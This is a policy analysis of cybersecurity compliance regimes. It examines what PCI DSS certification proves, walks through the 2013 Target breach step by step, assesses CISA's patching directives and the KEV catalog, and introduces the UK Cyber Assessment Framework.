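Richey's claim was about the findings of investigators, who look for failings only after a breach. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2010) includes a section on the company's compliance status in its outline for an investigator's report. Investigators know that someone got in and can trace the intruder's route back to whatever allowed it. An assessor at a company that has not been breached has no intrusion to trace and sees only a sample of sites and systems. Verizon's own 2015 report, as quoted by Digital Transactions, says that a pass proves only that the company could show compliance "at that moment" for the sample checked.

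The breach itself can also be evidence that the company was not complying. Group 10 requires companies to monitor access to card data, and group 11 requires them to test their defences. If thieves work unnoticed for three months, an investigator has good grounds to say the company did at least one of these badly.

Visa also had an interest in the finding. Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa might have removed the two processors from its list mainly to protect itself in future lawsuits. A contributor to Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called the distinction between passing an assessment and being compliant "a clever get-out for Visa". Visa's interest does not make the finding wrong, but Visa wrote the original rules, kept the list and announced the finding.

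Full compliance is also very hard to achieve. Version 3.2.1 had about 250 requirements. If a company had a 99 per cent chance of meeting each one on a given day, independently of the others, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of meeting them all. If ten such companies were breached at random and compliance gave no protection, there would still be a 43 per cent chance that none of the ten was fully compliant. Richey did not say how many breaches her claim covered.

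Verizon's evidence from nearly 300 breaches is harder to dismiss. If compliance made no difference, a full-compliance rate of 8 per cent would mean about 24 compliant companies in 300, and chance alone would almost never reduce that to zero. But a small difference in how strictly compliance was judged could explain most of the gap. If investigators after a breach found each requirement met 98 per cent of the time instead of 99, only 0.6 per cent of companies would pass them all, or about two in 300. The breached companies may also have differed from those in Verizon's interim data, all of which had hired an outside assessor.

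The assumption of independence is wrong, though, in a way that slightly helps the defenders. If the 4.5 per cent of controls missing in 2023 had been spread at random, practically no company would have been fully compliant, but 14.3 per cent were. Failures must therefore cluster in some companies, presumably the badly run ones, which are probably also easier to break into. Information Security Buzz reports that the breached companies in Verizon's 2017 report showed lower compliance in ten of the twelve groups. That is better evidence than the claim that none was perfect, because it measures how far each company fell short. But investigators examined these companies after a breach, while the companies they were compared with had time to prepare for an assessor. That preparation, or a selection effect, could explain the difference.

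A finding of non-compliance also does not show that the missing control let the thieves in. At the 2023 interim checks, about 28 per cent of companies fell short on keeping an inventory of their systems, and about 25 per cent on installing security updates. Either failure makes a company non-compliant, but an intruder can exploit a missing update directly and gains much less from an incomplete inventory.

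Visa's claim may well be literally true, but it is little evidence of how much protection compliance gives. It also defends the list of controls by implying that the certificate is unreliable. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) reports that fewer than half of organisations keep their controls in place for even a few months after validation. If so, banks and customers often rely on certificates that are no longer accurate. A regime in which most companies lapse soon after each check has a serious fault, even if every requirement in it is sensible.

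### What version 4.0.1 changed

Version 4.0 of PCI DSS appeared in March 2022 and replaced version 3.2.1 two years later. Version 4.0.1, of June 2024, corrected and clarified the text without adding or deleting requirements, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

The main change in method is the customised approach. Under the older "defined" approach, a company installs the control the standard specifies and the assessor follows the accompanying test. Under the customised approach, the company can meet the requirement's stated objective in its own way, which brings part of PCI DSS close to outcome-based regulation. Companies could already use a substitute, called a compensating control, if a technical or business constraint prevented them from following a rule as written, and about a quarter of Verizon's 2023 sample did so. The customised approach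 doesn't require such a constraint, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement because the standard's tests are written for the defined approach. The PCI Security Standards Council issued guidance on compensating controls and the customised approach because companies and assessors often misunderstood them (*PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*).

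Version 4.0 also added many duties. The compliance software company Strike Graph counts 13 that became compulsory in spring 2024 and 51 more that became compulsory after 31 March 2025. *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements* (Young, 2024) gives examples that include wider use of multi-factor login, protection against phishing and automated reviews of access logs. Automated reviews partly address the problem of lapses because they run all year, not just before an assessment.

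Two other new duties concern the scripts on payment pages, which are small programs, often from outside suppliers, that run in the customer's browser. Thieves tamper with these scripts to copy card details as the customer types, so encrypting or deleting the merchant's stored data does not stop them. Verizon's 2024 report describes a 2018 attack of this kind on an airline that affected 380,000 transactions. Merchants must now list the scripts with a reason for each, and must receive an alert when one changes. These duties became compulsory about seven years after the airline attack, which shows how slowly a prescriptive standard can respond to a new method. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*, merchants found the duties complicated, and the council modified one of its self-assessment questionnaires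 in response.

More requirements also make full compliance rarer. If the 64 new requirements were added to the 250 in the example above, the share of companies that met all of them on a given day would fall from about 8 to about 4 per cent.

There is no good evidence yet that version 4 has improved security. Verizon's 2024 report said it was too early to tell whether companies would maintain their controls better, and its data end in 2023, before any of the new requirements took effect. Later interim checks could show whether they do, but only breach figures for the same companies could show whether the new controls keep thieves out.

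## The 2013 Target breach, step by step

Companies rarely publish a detailed timeline of a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* points out that Target is an exception, possibly because its managers had to testify to Congress. On 26 March 2014, Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, gave senators an account of the breach with dates in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2014). The same day, the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff published their own account, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), in which they go through the stages of the attack and look for points where Target could have stopped it.

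Neither account is complete. Mulligan knew what Target's investigators had found so far, but the company was facing lawsuits, so he had reason to be careful. The staff worked from press reports and outside analyses, some of which relied on unnamed investigators or former employees. Target did not expect to finish its forensic examination until later in 2014.

Target had passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, which Mulligan said meant meeting about 300 requirements. According to Target's annual report, which the staff quote, an outside assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant. Intruders entered through a different portion of the network on 12 November.

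The table matches each step of the attack to the PCI DSS rule that applied. The Senate staff cited the numbered requirements from version 2.0, which was then in force.

| Step | How well established | PCI DSS rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal a refrigeration contractor's login, perhaps by mid-September | Target confirms the stolen login; date and method come from the press | None, as the contractor apparently handled no card data for Target | Out of scope |
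| Intruders enter the outer part of Target's network, 12 November | Target confirms it | 8.3: two-factor login for remote access to the payment network | Out of scope, if the outer part was properly isolated |
| They cross to the payment network | Target confirms it but could not explain it | 2.1: change or remove default accounts; 7.2: restrict access | Unknown; 2.1 was unmet if a press theory is right |
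| They put malware on the tills, mostly by 30 November | Target confirms the malware; dates come from unnamed investigators | 11.5: watch critical files for changes | Unmet, or met without effect |
| The malware reads card data in the tills' memory | Target confirms it | No rule to encrypt data there | Absent |
| Security software raises alerts, from about 28 November | Target confirms that staff saw some of the activity; details come from the press | Group 10: log and monitor access | Apparently met without effect |
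| Intruders send the data out, from 2 December | Outside analysts | Group 1: control network traffic | Unmet, or met without effect |
| The Justice Department alerts Target, 12 December | Target confirms it | No deadline for finding an intruder | Absent |

### The contractor's login

Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration company, connected to Target's network to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. When questioned by the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Mulligan agreed that poor security at a supplier had been a factor in the attack (hearing record, 2015).

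How the thieves got the login is less certain. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose reporting the Senate staff used heavily, wrote that the thieves had emailed malware to Fazio at least two months before the breach. His sources told him that Fazio used a free malware scanner that was meant for home users and did not provide real-time protection.

Mulligan told senators that Target reviewed high-risk suppliers periodically, medium-risk ones less often and low-risk ones not at all. He did not say how Target had rated Fazio, but a supplier that connected to Target's systems mainly to send invoices could easily have looked low-risk.

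A second login factor might have stopped the intruders at this point. A former Target manager told Krebs that the company rarely required one from minor contractors. PCI DSS did not make Target require one, because requirement 8.3 protected the payment network, which did not include the billing system.

### From the vendor portal to the tills

The intruders then moved from a supplier's network access to the tills, the step that matters most for judging the certificate and the one Target explained least. The Senate staff inferred from this movement that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Mulligan replied that, as he understood it, Target did have proper segmentation (barriers between parts of the network), and pointed out that it had been compliant two months earlier. He called the question of how the intruders had got across "excellent" and said he did not have the answer.

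The certificate only weakly supports his view. A pass suggests that the assessor accepted Target's barriers in September, but they may have failed in November. The staff's inference is also inconclusive. Mulligan testified that the intruders moved through the network with higher-level credentials, and even a well-divided network has to let administrators through.

Krebs and the security firm Dell SecureWorks suggested that the intruders used a default account from a common IT management program. Under Requirement 2.1, companies must change or remove such accounts. The theory does not explain how the intruders learned the password.

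Mulligan also said that anyone with access to the payment network needed two-factor login, as PCI DSS required. But requirement 8.3 concerned remote access, and by then the intruders were already inside Target's network. The current requirement, 8.4.2, is not limited to remote access and would have been a real obstacle if the intruders had to log in to the payment network as ordinary users.

On the tills, the malware copied data from the card's magnetic stripe before Target's system encrypted it. The encryption rule did not cover a till's memory, so Target was allowed to have readable data there. Requirement 11.5, on file monitoring, should have helped, because installing malware normally changes files. The Senate staff suggested meeting this requirement with whitelisting, which allows only approved programs to run. Target sped up its installation of whitelisting on the tills after the breach.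 Mulligan did not say what other file monitoring the tills had in November or whether it had detected anything.

Experts disagreed about how skilled the attackers were. Krebs reported that versions of the malware sold for between $1,800 and $2,300. A director at the antivirus company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated". Reuters reported that Visa had issued two warnings about this type of malware earlier in 2013, so retailers had reason to expect it.

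### The alerts and the removal of the data

Target's systems recorded more than a billion events a day. Software reduced these to a few hundred for the staff of the company's security centre, who opened dozens of cases daily. Mulligan testified that the staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity, and that Target was now asking "hard questions" about their judgement. The staff therefore looked at some of the alerts and decided not to act, rather than ignoring them all.

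Press reports make that decision look worse. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, a FireEye malware detection system sent urgent alerts each time the intruders installed the software to carry the data out. Dell SecureWorks dated the first installation to 30 November, the Saturday after Thanksgiving. Target had not let the FireEye system delete malware automatically. Its Symantec antivirus software had also detected suspicious activity on the same server around 28 November.

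The security firm Seculert found that the card data began to leave Target's network on 2 December. If these dates are right, Target had about two days in which acting on an alert could have kept the data from leaving. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff noted, as a possible excuse, that the FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and that Target's employees might have dismissed it if the system raised alarms often.

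Over the next two weeks the intruders collected 11 gigabytes of data through a server in Russia. Their software sent it out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Central time, presumably to hide it among ordinary daytime traffic. The software sent the data unencrypted, using a standard file transfer method. The staff pointed out that Target could have blocked such transfers with a list of approved destinations.

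The Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity on the evening of 12 December, 30 days after the intruders got in. Target removed the malware from nearly all its tills on 15 December and, according to the Congressional Research Service, removed the rest on 18 December. It announced the breach the next day, after Krebs had reported it.

The thieves took details of about 40 million cards used in Target's US stores between 27 November and 18 December. They also took up to 70 million records with names, postal addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. At least 12 million people appear in both sets, so the breach affected at most 98 million customers, not the often-quoted 110 million.

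### What the breach cost

Target spent $61 million on the breach in 2013 and $191 million in 2014, before insurance, according to the law firm Mintz's *Target Data Breach Price Tag* (2015). In its annual report for fiscal 2016, the last full account, Target (2017) reported total expenses of $292 million, of which insurance had paid $90 million. The remaining $202 million comes to about $5 for each stolen card.

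Those expenses included the investigation, credit monitoring, extra call-centre staff, legal costs and the claims Target expected from the card networks. Target faced more than 100 legal actions. By January 2017 it had resolved the most significant claims, though its report does not list the cost of each settlement. Target also settled with state attorneys general in 2017, and the Connecticut Attorney General has published the agreement.

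The final bill was lower than some had predicted, with one industry analyst forecasting card-industry fines alone of $400 million to $1.1 billion. But Target's figures leave out what the breach cost others. At the hearing, Senator Claire McCaskill cited an estimate of about $200 million for banks and credit unions, which had to replace cards. Outside estimates of the fraudulent charges ranged from $240 million to $2.2 billion. Ellen Richey of Visa testified that fraud was running well below the 2 to 5 per cent of stolen accounts she would normally expect.

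### The banks' suit against the assessor

On 24 March 2014, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued both Target and the assessor, Trustwave, which had validated Heartland before its breach. They claimed "monumental" losses to card issuers (Stempel, *Target, security auditor Trustwave are sued over data breach*, Reuters) and sought at least $5 million in damages (*Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target*, American Banker).

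In the complaint, which SC Media quotes, the banks alleged "on information and belief" that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems on 20 September and reported no vulnerabilities. This means they believed it but did not claim to know it first-hand. Even if the allegation was true, a scan is much narrower than a full assessment and would not normally test the barriers between the vendor portal and the tills.

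The banks also alleged that Trustwave monitored Target's network. Trustwave denied this and denied processing card data for Target. eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* points out that Trustwave's statement did not address whether it had carried out the PCI DSS assessment. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company did not confirm who its customers were. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* nevertheless states as fact that Trustwave had told the retailer that Target was compliant.

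Trustmark withdrew on 28 March and Green Bank on 31 March. Neither gave a reason, and both kept the right to sue again. The case had lasted a week, so no court considered whether the assessment was sound. A court might not have considered it even if the case had continued. A commentator told Digital Transactions that an assessor owes a duty only to the merchant that hires it, not to the banks that issue the cards.

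### Which explanations fit

The best-supported of the five explanations for a breach at a certified company is that controls were in place but people did not act on the warnings. Mulligan conceded the main part of this, and press reports on the FireEye alerts add further support. A stricter assessment would probably not have helped, because an assessor can check that staff review alerts but cannot easily predict what they will decide about one alert among several hundred on a holiday weekend.

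The intruders were able to get into Target's network because the rule on two-factor login did not cover the supplier portal. The rule's scope does not fully explain how they reached the tills. If the portal had an open route to the tills, it was not isolated from card data and should have been in scope. The assessor may have accepted a barrier that did not work, or Target may have opened a gap in it after September. The barrier may also have worked as designed and let the intruders through because they had an administrator's login.

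The standard also had gaps. Version 2.0 allowed readable card data in the tills' memory, and it did not require two of the improvements Mulligan listed, whitelisting on the tills and wider use of two-factor login at the network's edge.

There is little evidence that Target stopped complying after September. Going by Verizon's figures, two months is long enough for controls to lapse, but neither Mulligan nor the Senate staff identified a control that Target had in September and had lost by November. The card networks claimed money from Target, presumably because they thought it had been out of compliance. Richey told the Senate Commerce Committee that Visa and Mastercard shift some losses to a merchant when it is shown to have been out of compliance. But the claims don't establish whether Target's noncompliance began before or after the assessment.

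The assessor may therefore have made an error, but this has not been proven. An outsider would have to compare the assessor's report with what the forensic investigators found that winter to tell such an error from a later lapse in compliance. Target never published the report, and the banks dropped their suit before they could obtain it through the court.

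## CISA directives and the case for a few specific orders

FISMA and PCI DSS impose so many duties that important ones can be overlooked, as the smart card requirement was at OPM. Narrow mandates are meant to avoid this, and the US government has issued them since 2015 as Binding Operational Directives.

### What a directive is and how CISA checks it

A Binding Operational Directive (BOD) is a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security issues BODs under FISMA, and CISA, part of the department, drafts them and oversees compliance. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. They cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency, but the agency must make sure the contractor complies.

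CISA's most independent check is an external scan. The agency being scanned neither chooses nor pays its assessor, unlike a company under PCI DSS. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) describes how automated tools probe each agency's internet-facing systems for known flaws, much as an attacker would. CISA then sends the agency a weekly report listing the flaws, affected systems and remedies.

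The scan doesn't cover systems inside the network, though. GAO reviewed five directives and found that CISA had verified compliance with two of them by scanning. For the other three it relied on the agencies' own reports, partly because its scanners couldn't reach many of the devices and partly because it lacked the staff to inspect them by hand. GAO asked for a plan to spot-check those reports. FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020) reports that CISA proposed to use two existing programmes, one of them Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation. CISA official Eric Goldstein told Congress that by 2023 CISA had a real-time view of vulnerabilities at 102 agencies, according to The Record's *CISA*.

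### Deadlines by severity

The first directive, BOD 15-01 of May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical vulnerability that the scans found on an internet-facing system. Agencies previously had no deadline. An agency that needed longer had to send Homeland Security a plan and monthly updates. The table shows the results GAO published.

| Year starting 21 May | Fixed within 30 days | Median time to fix | Average time to fix |
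|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

This is some of the best evidence for any regime covered so far, because the figures come from the government's own scans rather than from the agencies. But GAO gives no figures from before the directive, so it is unclear how much of the improvement had already begun. The gain also shrank in the fourth year, which Homeland Security blamed on a 35-day government shutdown that put many of the staff who fix vulnerabilities on forced leave. The shutdown may not fully explain the drop. If flaws turned up evenly through the year, and agencies missed the deadline for every one found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, the share fixed on time would have fallen only from 85 to about 70 per cent. A backlog after the shutdown could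 account for the rest, but so could slackening effort.

BOD 19-02 replaced this order in April 2019. It cut the deadline for critical vulnerabilities to 15 days and added a 30-day deadline for those rated "high".

### The KEV catalog

Both orders relied on severity ratings, which reflect how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, but not whether attackers are using it. CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains that these ratings are a poor guide because attackers have publicly exploited fewer than 4 per cent of known vulnerabilities, and many "critical" ones have been exploited only in a laboratory. Attackers also combine flaws with modest ratings, using one to get in and others to gain more control.

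BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, therefore set up the KEV catalog and ordered agencies to fix the vulnerabilities listed in it on both internal and internet-facing systems. A vulnerability must meet three conditions to be listed.

1. It has a CVE number, an identifier in the public register of software flaws.
2. There is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack. A demonstration that an attack is possible is not enough.
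3. There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer.

The directive set a default deadline of two weeks, or six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before 2021. CISA could change the deadline for a grave risk. Later accounts give other figures. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* gives 15 days for internet-facing systems and 25 for others, while The Record gives three weeks. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not install an update in time had to take the system off its network or isolate it.

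BOD 22-01 was narrower than FISMA, but it did not replace any of FISMA's duties. CISA told agencies they still had to deal with other vulnerabilities under existing rules. The directive also had process requirements of its own, giving agencies 60 days to rewrite their procedures, assign roles and set up internal tracking.

### BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04. It kept the KEV catalog but made the deadline depend on four questions:

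- **Public exposure:** can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- **KEV status:** is the vulnerability in the catalog?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to breaking in?
- **Technical impact:** does the flaw give an attacker total control of the software (or reveal everything on the system), or only partial control?

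CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE number. Each agency must work out which of its systems are exposed. The deadlines below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the directive from CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They match the copy of the directive's table in InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*.

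| In KEV catalog? | Can be automated? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
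| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw with three or four of the dangerous answers, and never more than 14 days to fix a flaw in the catalog. CISA found that only about 1 per cent of agencies' vulnerabilities would need fixing within three days and that more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

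Suppose an agency runs file-sharing software on two servers, and the software has a flaw listed in the catalog. The flaw gives an attacker total control, but the attacker has to exploit it by hand. The public can reach the first server, so the agency has three days to install the update there and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Only staff inside the network can reach the second server, so the agency has 14 days to update it and does not have to check for a break-in.

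The check is needed because an update closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. The order of work also matters, since updating or restarting a server can destroy evidence. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives CISA's recommended timetable. An agency identifies the affected systems within two hours of the flaw being added to the catalog, copies the contents of their memory and installs the update within a day, analyses the evidence on the second day, and finishes a report by the end of the third.

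The agency could also disconnect the first server from the public internet, which would move it to the 14-day deadline. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that taking a system off the internet can lengthen the deadline for 76.7 per cent of its flaws. Tenable sells vulnerability scanners, but the table also shows that disconnecting a system can lengthen its deadlines. This is a good incentive, because the easiest way to get a longer deadline also makes the system harder to attack.

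An agency could get the same extra time by wrongly recording an exposed server as internal. CISA's scans can catch this only if CISA knows the server's address. The directive therefore requires agencies to keep their systems open to the scans and to attest every quarter to their exposed addresses and domain names, according to CISA (2026). If a server is missing from that list, CISA again relies on the agency's self-assessment.

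Agencies had to revise their policies by 7 August 2026 and must meet the new deadlines from 7 December, so there are no results yet. CISA seems to have started using the new logic already. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), CISA gave agencies three days in August to fix a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server and two weeks to fix a 2015 flaw that helps only an attacker who is already on the machine. Under BOD 22-01, the default deadline for both would have been six months.

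### Whether agencies patched faster

Goldstein and colleagues reported CISA's main results for the KEV catalog in 2023. Federal agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws since November 2021. The percentage of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 per cent at the agencies, and by 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans. Listed flaws were fixed an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems.

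The gap between 72 and 31 per cent is some evidence that the order itself made a difference. Both groups could read the catalog and both received scan reports, but only the agencies had to act on them. If both groups had started with the same number of overdue flaws, the agencies would have ended with about 40 per cent as many as the others.

But CISA did not say how large a backlog either group started with. Agencies that began with a large one would have found it easier to make a big percentage cut. The agencies also had the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation dashboard, which marked listed flaws automatically. The other bodies had volunteered for scanning, so a selection effect could also have skewed the comparison in either direction. Keen volunteers would improve quickly without an order, but they may also have had less left to improve.

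The nine-day gap is weaker evidence. A flaw enters the catalog only if attackers are using it and a remedy exists, so administrators would probably fix it sooner than other flaws anyway. Organisations outside the federal government seem to do so without being ordered to. According to a later CISA summary, organisations in general fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster than unlisted ones. Proteus Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 35 times faster than others*, a repost of a press report with the decimal point missing from its title, adds that about 40 per cent of organisations outside the federal government meet CISA's deadlines.

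None of these figures counts breaches. Goldstein also told Congress that the "attack surface" from listed flaws on internet-facing systems had shrunk by 79 per cent between fiscal 2022 and 2023, but that too measures open holes and not intrusions. Faster patching should prevent some attacks, but an agency that fixes a flaw on day 20 instead of day 60 gains nothing against an intruder who arrived on day 1. Nor does patching stop someone with a stolen password, which is how the intruders got into OPM and Target. (A later section looks at studies that compare patching with other controls.)

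More recent data from outside the government are discouraging. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that these organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools, contributed an analysis of more than a billion remediation records from four years of the report, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

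Most of these organisations are free to ignore CISA's deadlines, so the decline suggests that a public list of urgent flaws is not enough without something to make organisations act on it. It does not show that the orders have stopped working on agencies. The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to fix was also higher than the year before. If agencies face the same growth, CISA's results from 2023 may overstate their current performance.

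### An order about email and websites

Narrow mandates can cover more than patching. BOD 18-01, issued in October 2017, ordered agencies to encrypt connections to all their public websites, switch off several outdated encryption methods, and protect their email against forgery. The most demanding email requirement was to use a system called DMARC to tell other mail servers to reject messages that falsely claim to come from the agency. Agencies had between 90 days and a year to comply, depending on the requirement.

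Much of the benefit goes to members of the public who would otherwise receive forged government email. An agency that considered only its own risk might never have adopted these settings, which is a good reason to require them. They are also visible from outside, so CISA could check every one.

According to GAO, by May 2019 agencies had met each requirement on between 83 and 99 per cent of their domains, but only six of 83 agencies (7 per cent) had met every requirement on every domain. That was the same number as in October 2018, as three agencies had reached full compliance since then and three had fallen out of it. One agency in GAO's sample had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts, and a lapse on any one of them was enough to rule out full compliance. As with PCI DSS, the share of organisations in full compliance is a poor measure of how widely they have adopted the controls.

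Some of the failures were beyond the agencies' control. More than 50 agencies used email suppliers that did not let them switch off one of the outdated methods. Homeland Security granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline. GAO found that the department often consulted the standards body NIST only a week or two before issuing a directive, and that it had not consulted the government's purchasing agency about suppliers before issuing this one. Earlier consultation might have revealed the problem.

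### Objections to the orders

The catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used, so it comes too late for the first victims. By CISA's own figures, 42 per cent of exploited flaws are used on the day of disclosure, and half within two days. The catalog is also incomplete. CISA said only that attackers had exploited less than 4 per cent of the more than 160,000 vulnerabilities then on record, or fewer than about 6,400, but the catalog had just over 1,000 entries in 2023.

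CISA replies that it updates the catalog within 24 hours of getting evidence, and that old flaws remain dangerous because attackers return to them. Early updates still protect everyone the attackers have not yet reached. In the worst cases, BOD 26-04 no longer waits for an attack. It sets a three-day deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw on an exposed system if attackers can automate its exploitation and gain total control. The law firm Wiley Rein objects, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the catalog. The three-day rule partly answers this objection, but the table never requires a forensic check for an unlisted flaw, even though the first victims of such a flaw need one most.

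Wiley Rein also points out that the guidance does not cover vulnerabilities with no available patch. CISA has always kept these out of the catalog unless there is another remedy. Goldstein and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that defenders gain little from knowing about a flaw they cannot act on. They say that CISA presses the manufacturer for an update and, if none appears, publishes other advice. But an order to disconnect the product would still serve a purpose when no update exists. Homeland Security could use its separate power to issue emergency directives for this, though it had issued only one by November 2019.

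The lack of penalties looks more serious after the OPM breach. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that BOD 22-01 made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines. GAO found that some agencies had missed deadlines under four of the five directives it reviewed. In FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019), a congressional staffer said that Congress might revise the power to issue directives, but that a bill would face disputes over jurisdiction.

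Even so, the share of critical flaws that agencies fixed on time rose from 58 to 87 per cent in a year without any fines. One likely reason is that the order required something specific and CISA checked every week, whereas FISMA audits are annual. Agencies face no penalty comparable to the one that cloud companies serving the government now face. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies these companies, will make them follow matching rules from 7 December and will revoke the certification of any that still do not after 7 March 2027.

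The newest objection is that a three-day deadline is too short. Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". AFCEA reports that Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, replied that agencies should be able to meet the deadline and that CISA had deliberately not chosen 24 hours. AFCEA also notes that agencies have recently lost staff and money.

Past orders suggest that whether agencies meet the three-day deadline will depend largely on the kind of repair. In 2016, BOD 16-02 gave agencies 45 days to secure vulnerable firewalls and other network devices. They had dealt with about half after six months and finished nearly two years late, partly because many devices were too old to update and had to be replaced. BOD 18-02 gave agencies 30 days to fix serious weaknesses in their most important systems. They missed that deadline for 160 of 196 weaknesses, some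 of which required redesigning a network. The three-day rule mostly concerns updates that already exist, which are much easier to make. But even in the two best years under BOD 15-01, agencies took a median of six days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system. They were allowed 30 days, though, so they had little reason to finish in three.

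## The UK Cyber Assessment Framework and the case for regulating outcomes

CISA can set one deadline for every agency because installing an update is much the same job everywhere. Most other security tasks vary more between hospitals, waterworks and railways. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, therefore wrote its 2018 Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) to describe the condition an organisation should be in and leave the method open, rather than give every organisation the same list of controls.

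### Why the NCSC avoided a checklist

The current edition, the NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, lists eight design requirements, one of which is to "discourage assessments being carried out as tick-box exercises". It does not specify how to achieve each outcome because the best approach varies with an organisation's circumstances. A fixed list of measures would make some organisations do things that don't help them, and would miss things that matter to others.

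Under the framework, some habits that checklists encourage also count as signs of failure. An organisation fails on risk management if it picks controls from a catalogue without considering how they contribute to its security. It fails on training if it measures success only by the number of people reached. The congressional report card for FISMA, by contrast, gave agencies points for training staff whether or not the training worked.

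### From four objectives to 41 judgements

The framework has four objectives, which break down into 14 principles and then into 41 narrower statements called contributing outcomes.

| Objective | Principles | Contributing outcomes | Example of a contributing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | 4 | 9 | The board directs security effectively |
| B. Protecting against attack | 6 | 20 | The organisation manages known vulnerabilities |
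| C. Detecting security events | 2 | 7 | Staff identify real incidents among the alerts |
| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | 2 | 5 | The organisation rehearses its response plans |

Each contributing outcome has a table of indicators of good practice, which are short statements about the organisation. The assessor grades the outcome by comparing these statements with what the organisation does. "Achieved" normally requires every indicator in its column to be true, although another measure can make up for an indicator that does not apply. If any statement in the "not achieved" column is true, the outcome is normally graded "not achieved". Some outcomes also have a middle grade, "partially achieved", which the NCSC reserves for arrangements that bring a specific and worthwhile benefit.

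Suppose a water company is assessed on the outcome for managing known vulnerabilities. It tracks newly announced flaws in all its software and updates its internet-facing systems within ten days. The company has used a firewall rule for eight months to block a flaw in one internal server, because installing the update would mean stopping a treatment plant. Two control computers run software the manufacturer no longer supports, so the company has isolated them and ordered replacements. Its own staff test for vulnerabilities every year.

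| Subject | Needed for "partially achieved" | Needed for "achieved" | The water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of its exposure | Current | Current | Meets both |
| Fixing flaws | Prompt on internet-facing systems; temporary measures may last longer elsewhere | Prompt everywhere | Meets the lower grade only |
| Testing | Regular | Regular, with outside testers to verify the results | Meets the lower grade only |
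| Unsupported software | Temporary protection while it moves to supported products | As much supported software as possible | Meets the lower grade; the higher one is arguable |

The company's grade is "partially achieved" if none of the five statements in the "not achieved" column is true. One of these is that the organisation does not fix externally exposed flaws promptly, but the framework does not define "promptly" in days. An assessor who thinks ten days is too long for a system that outsiders can reach would have to choose "not achieved", while another could reasonably accept ten days. By contrast, a US agency under CISA's latest directive could look up whether it had three days or 14 to fix the flaw.

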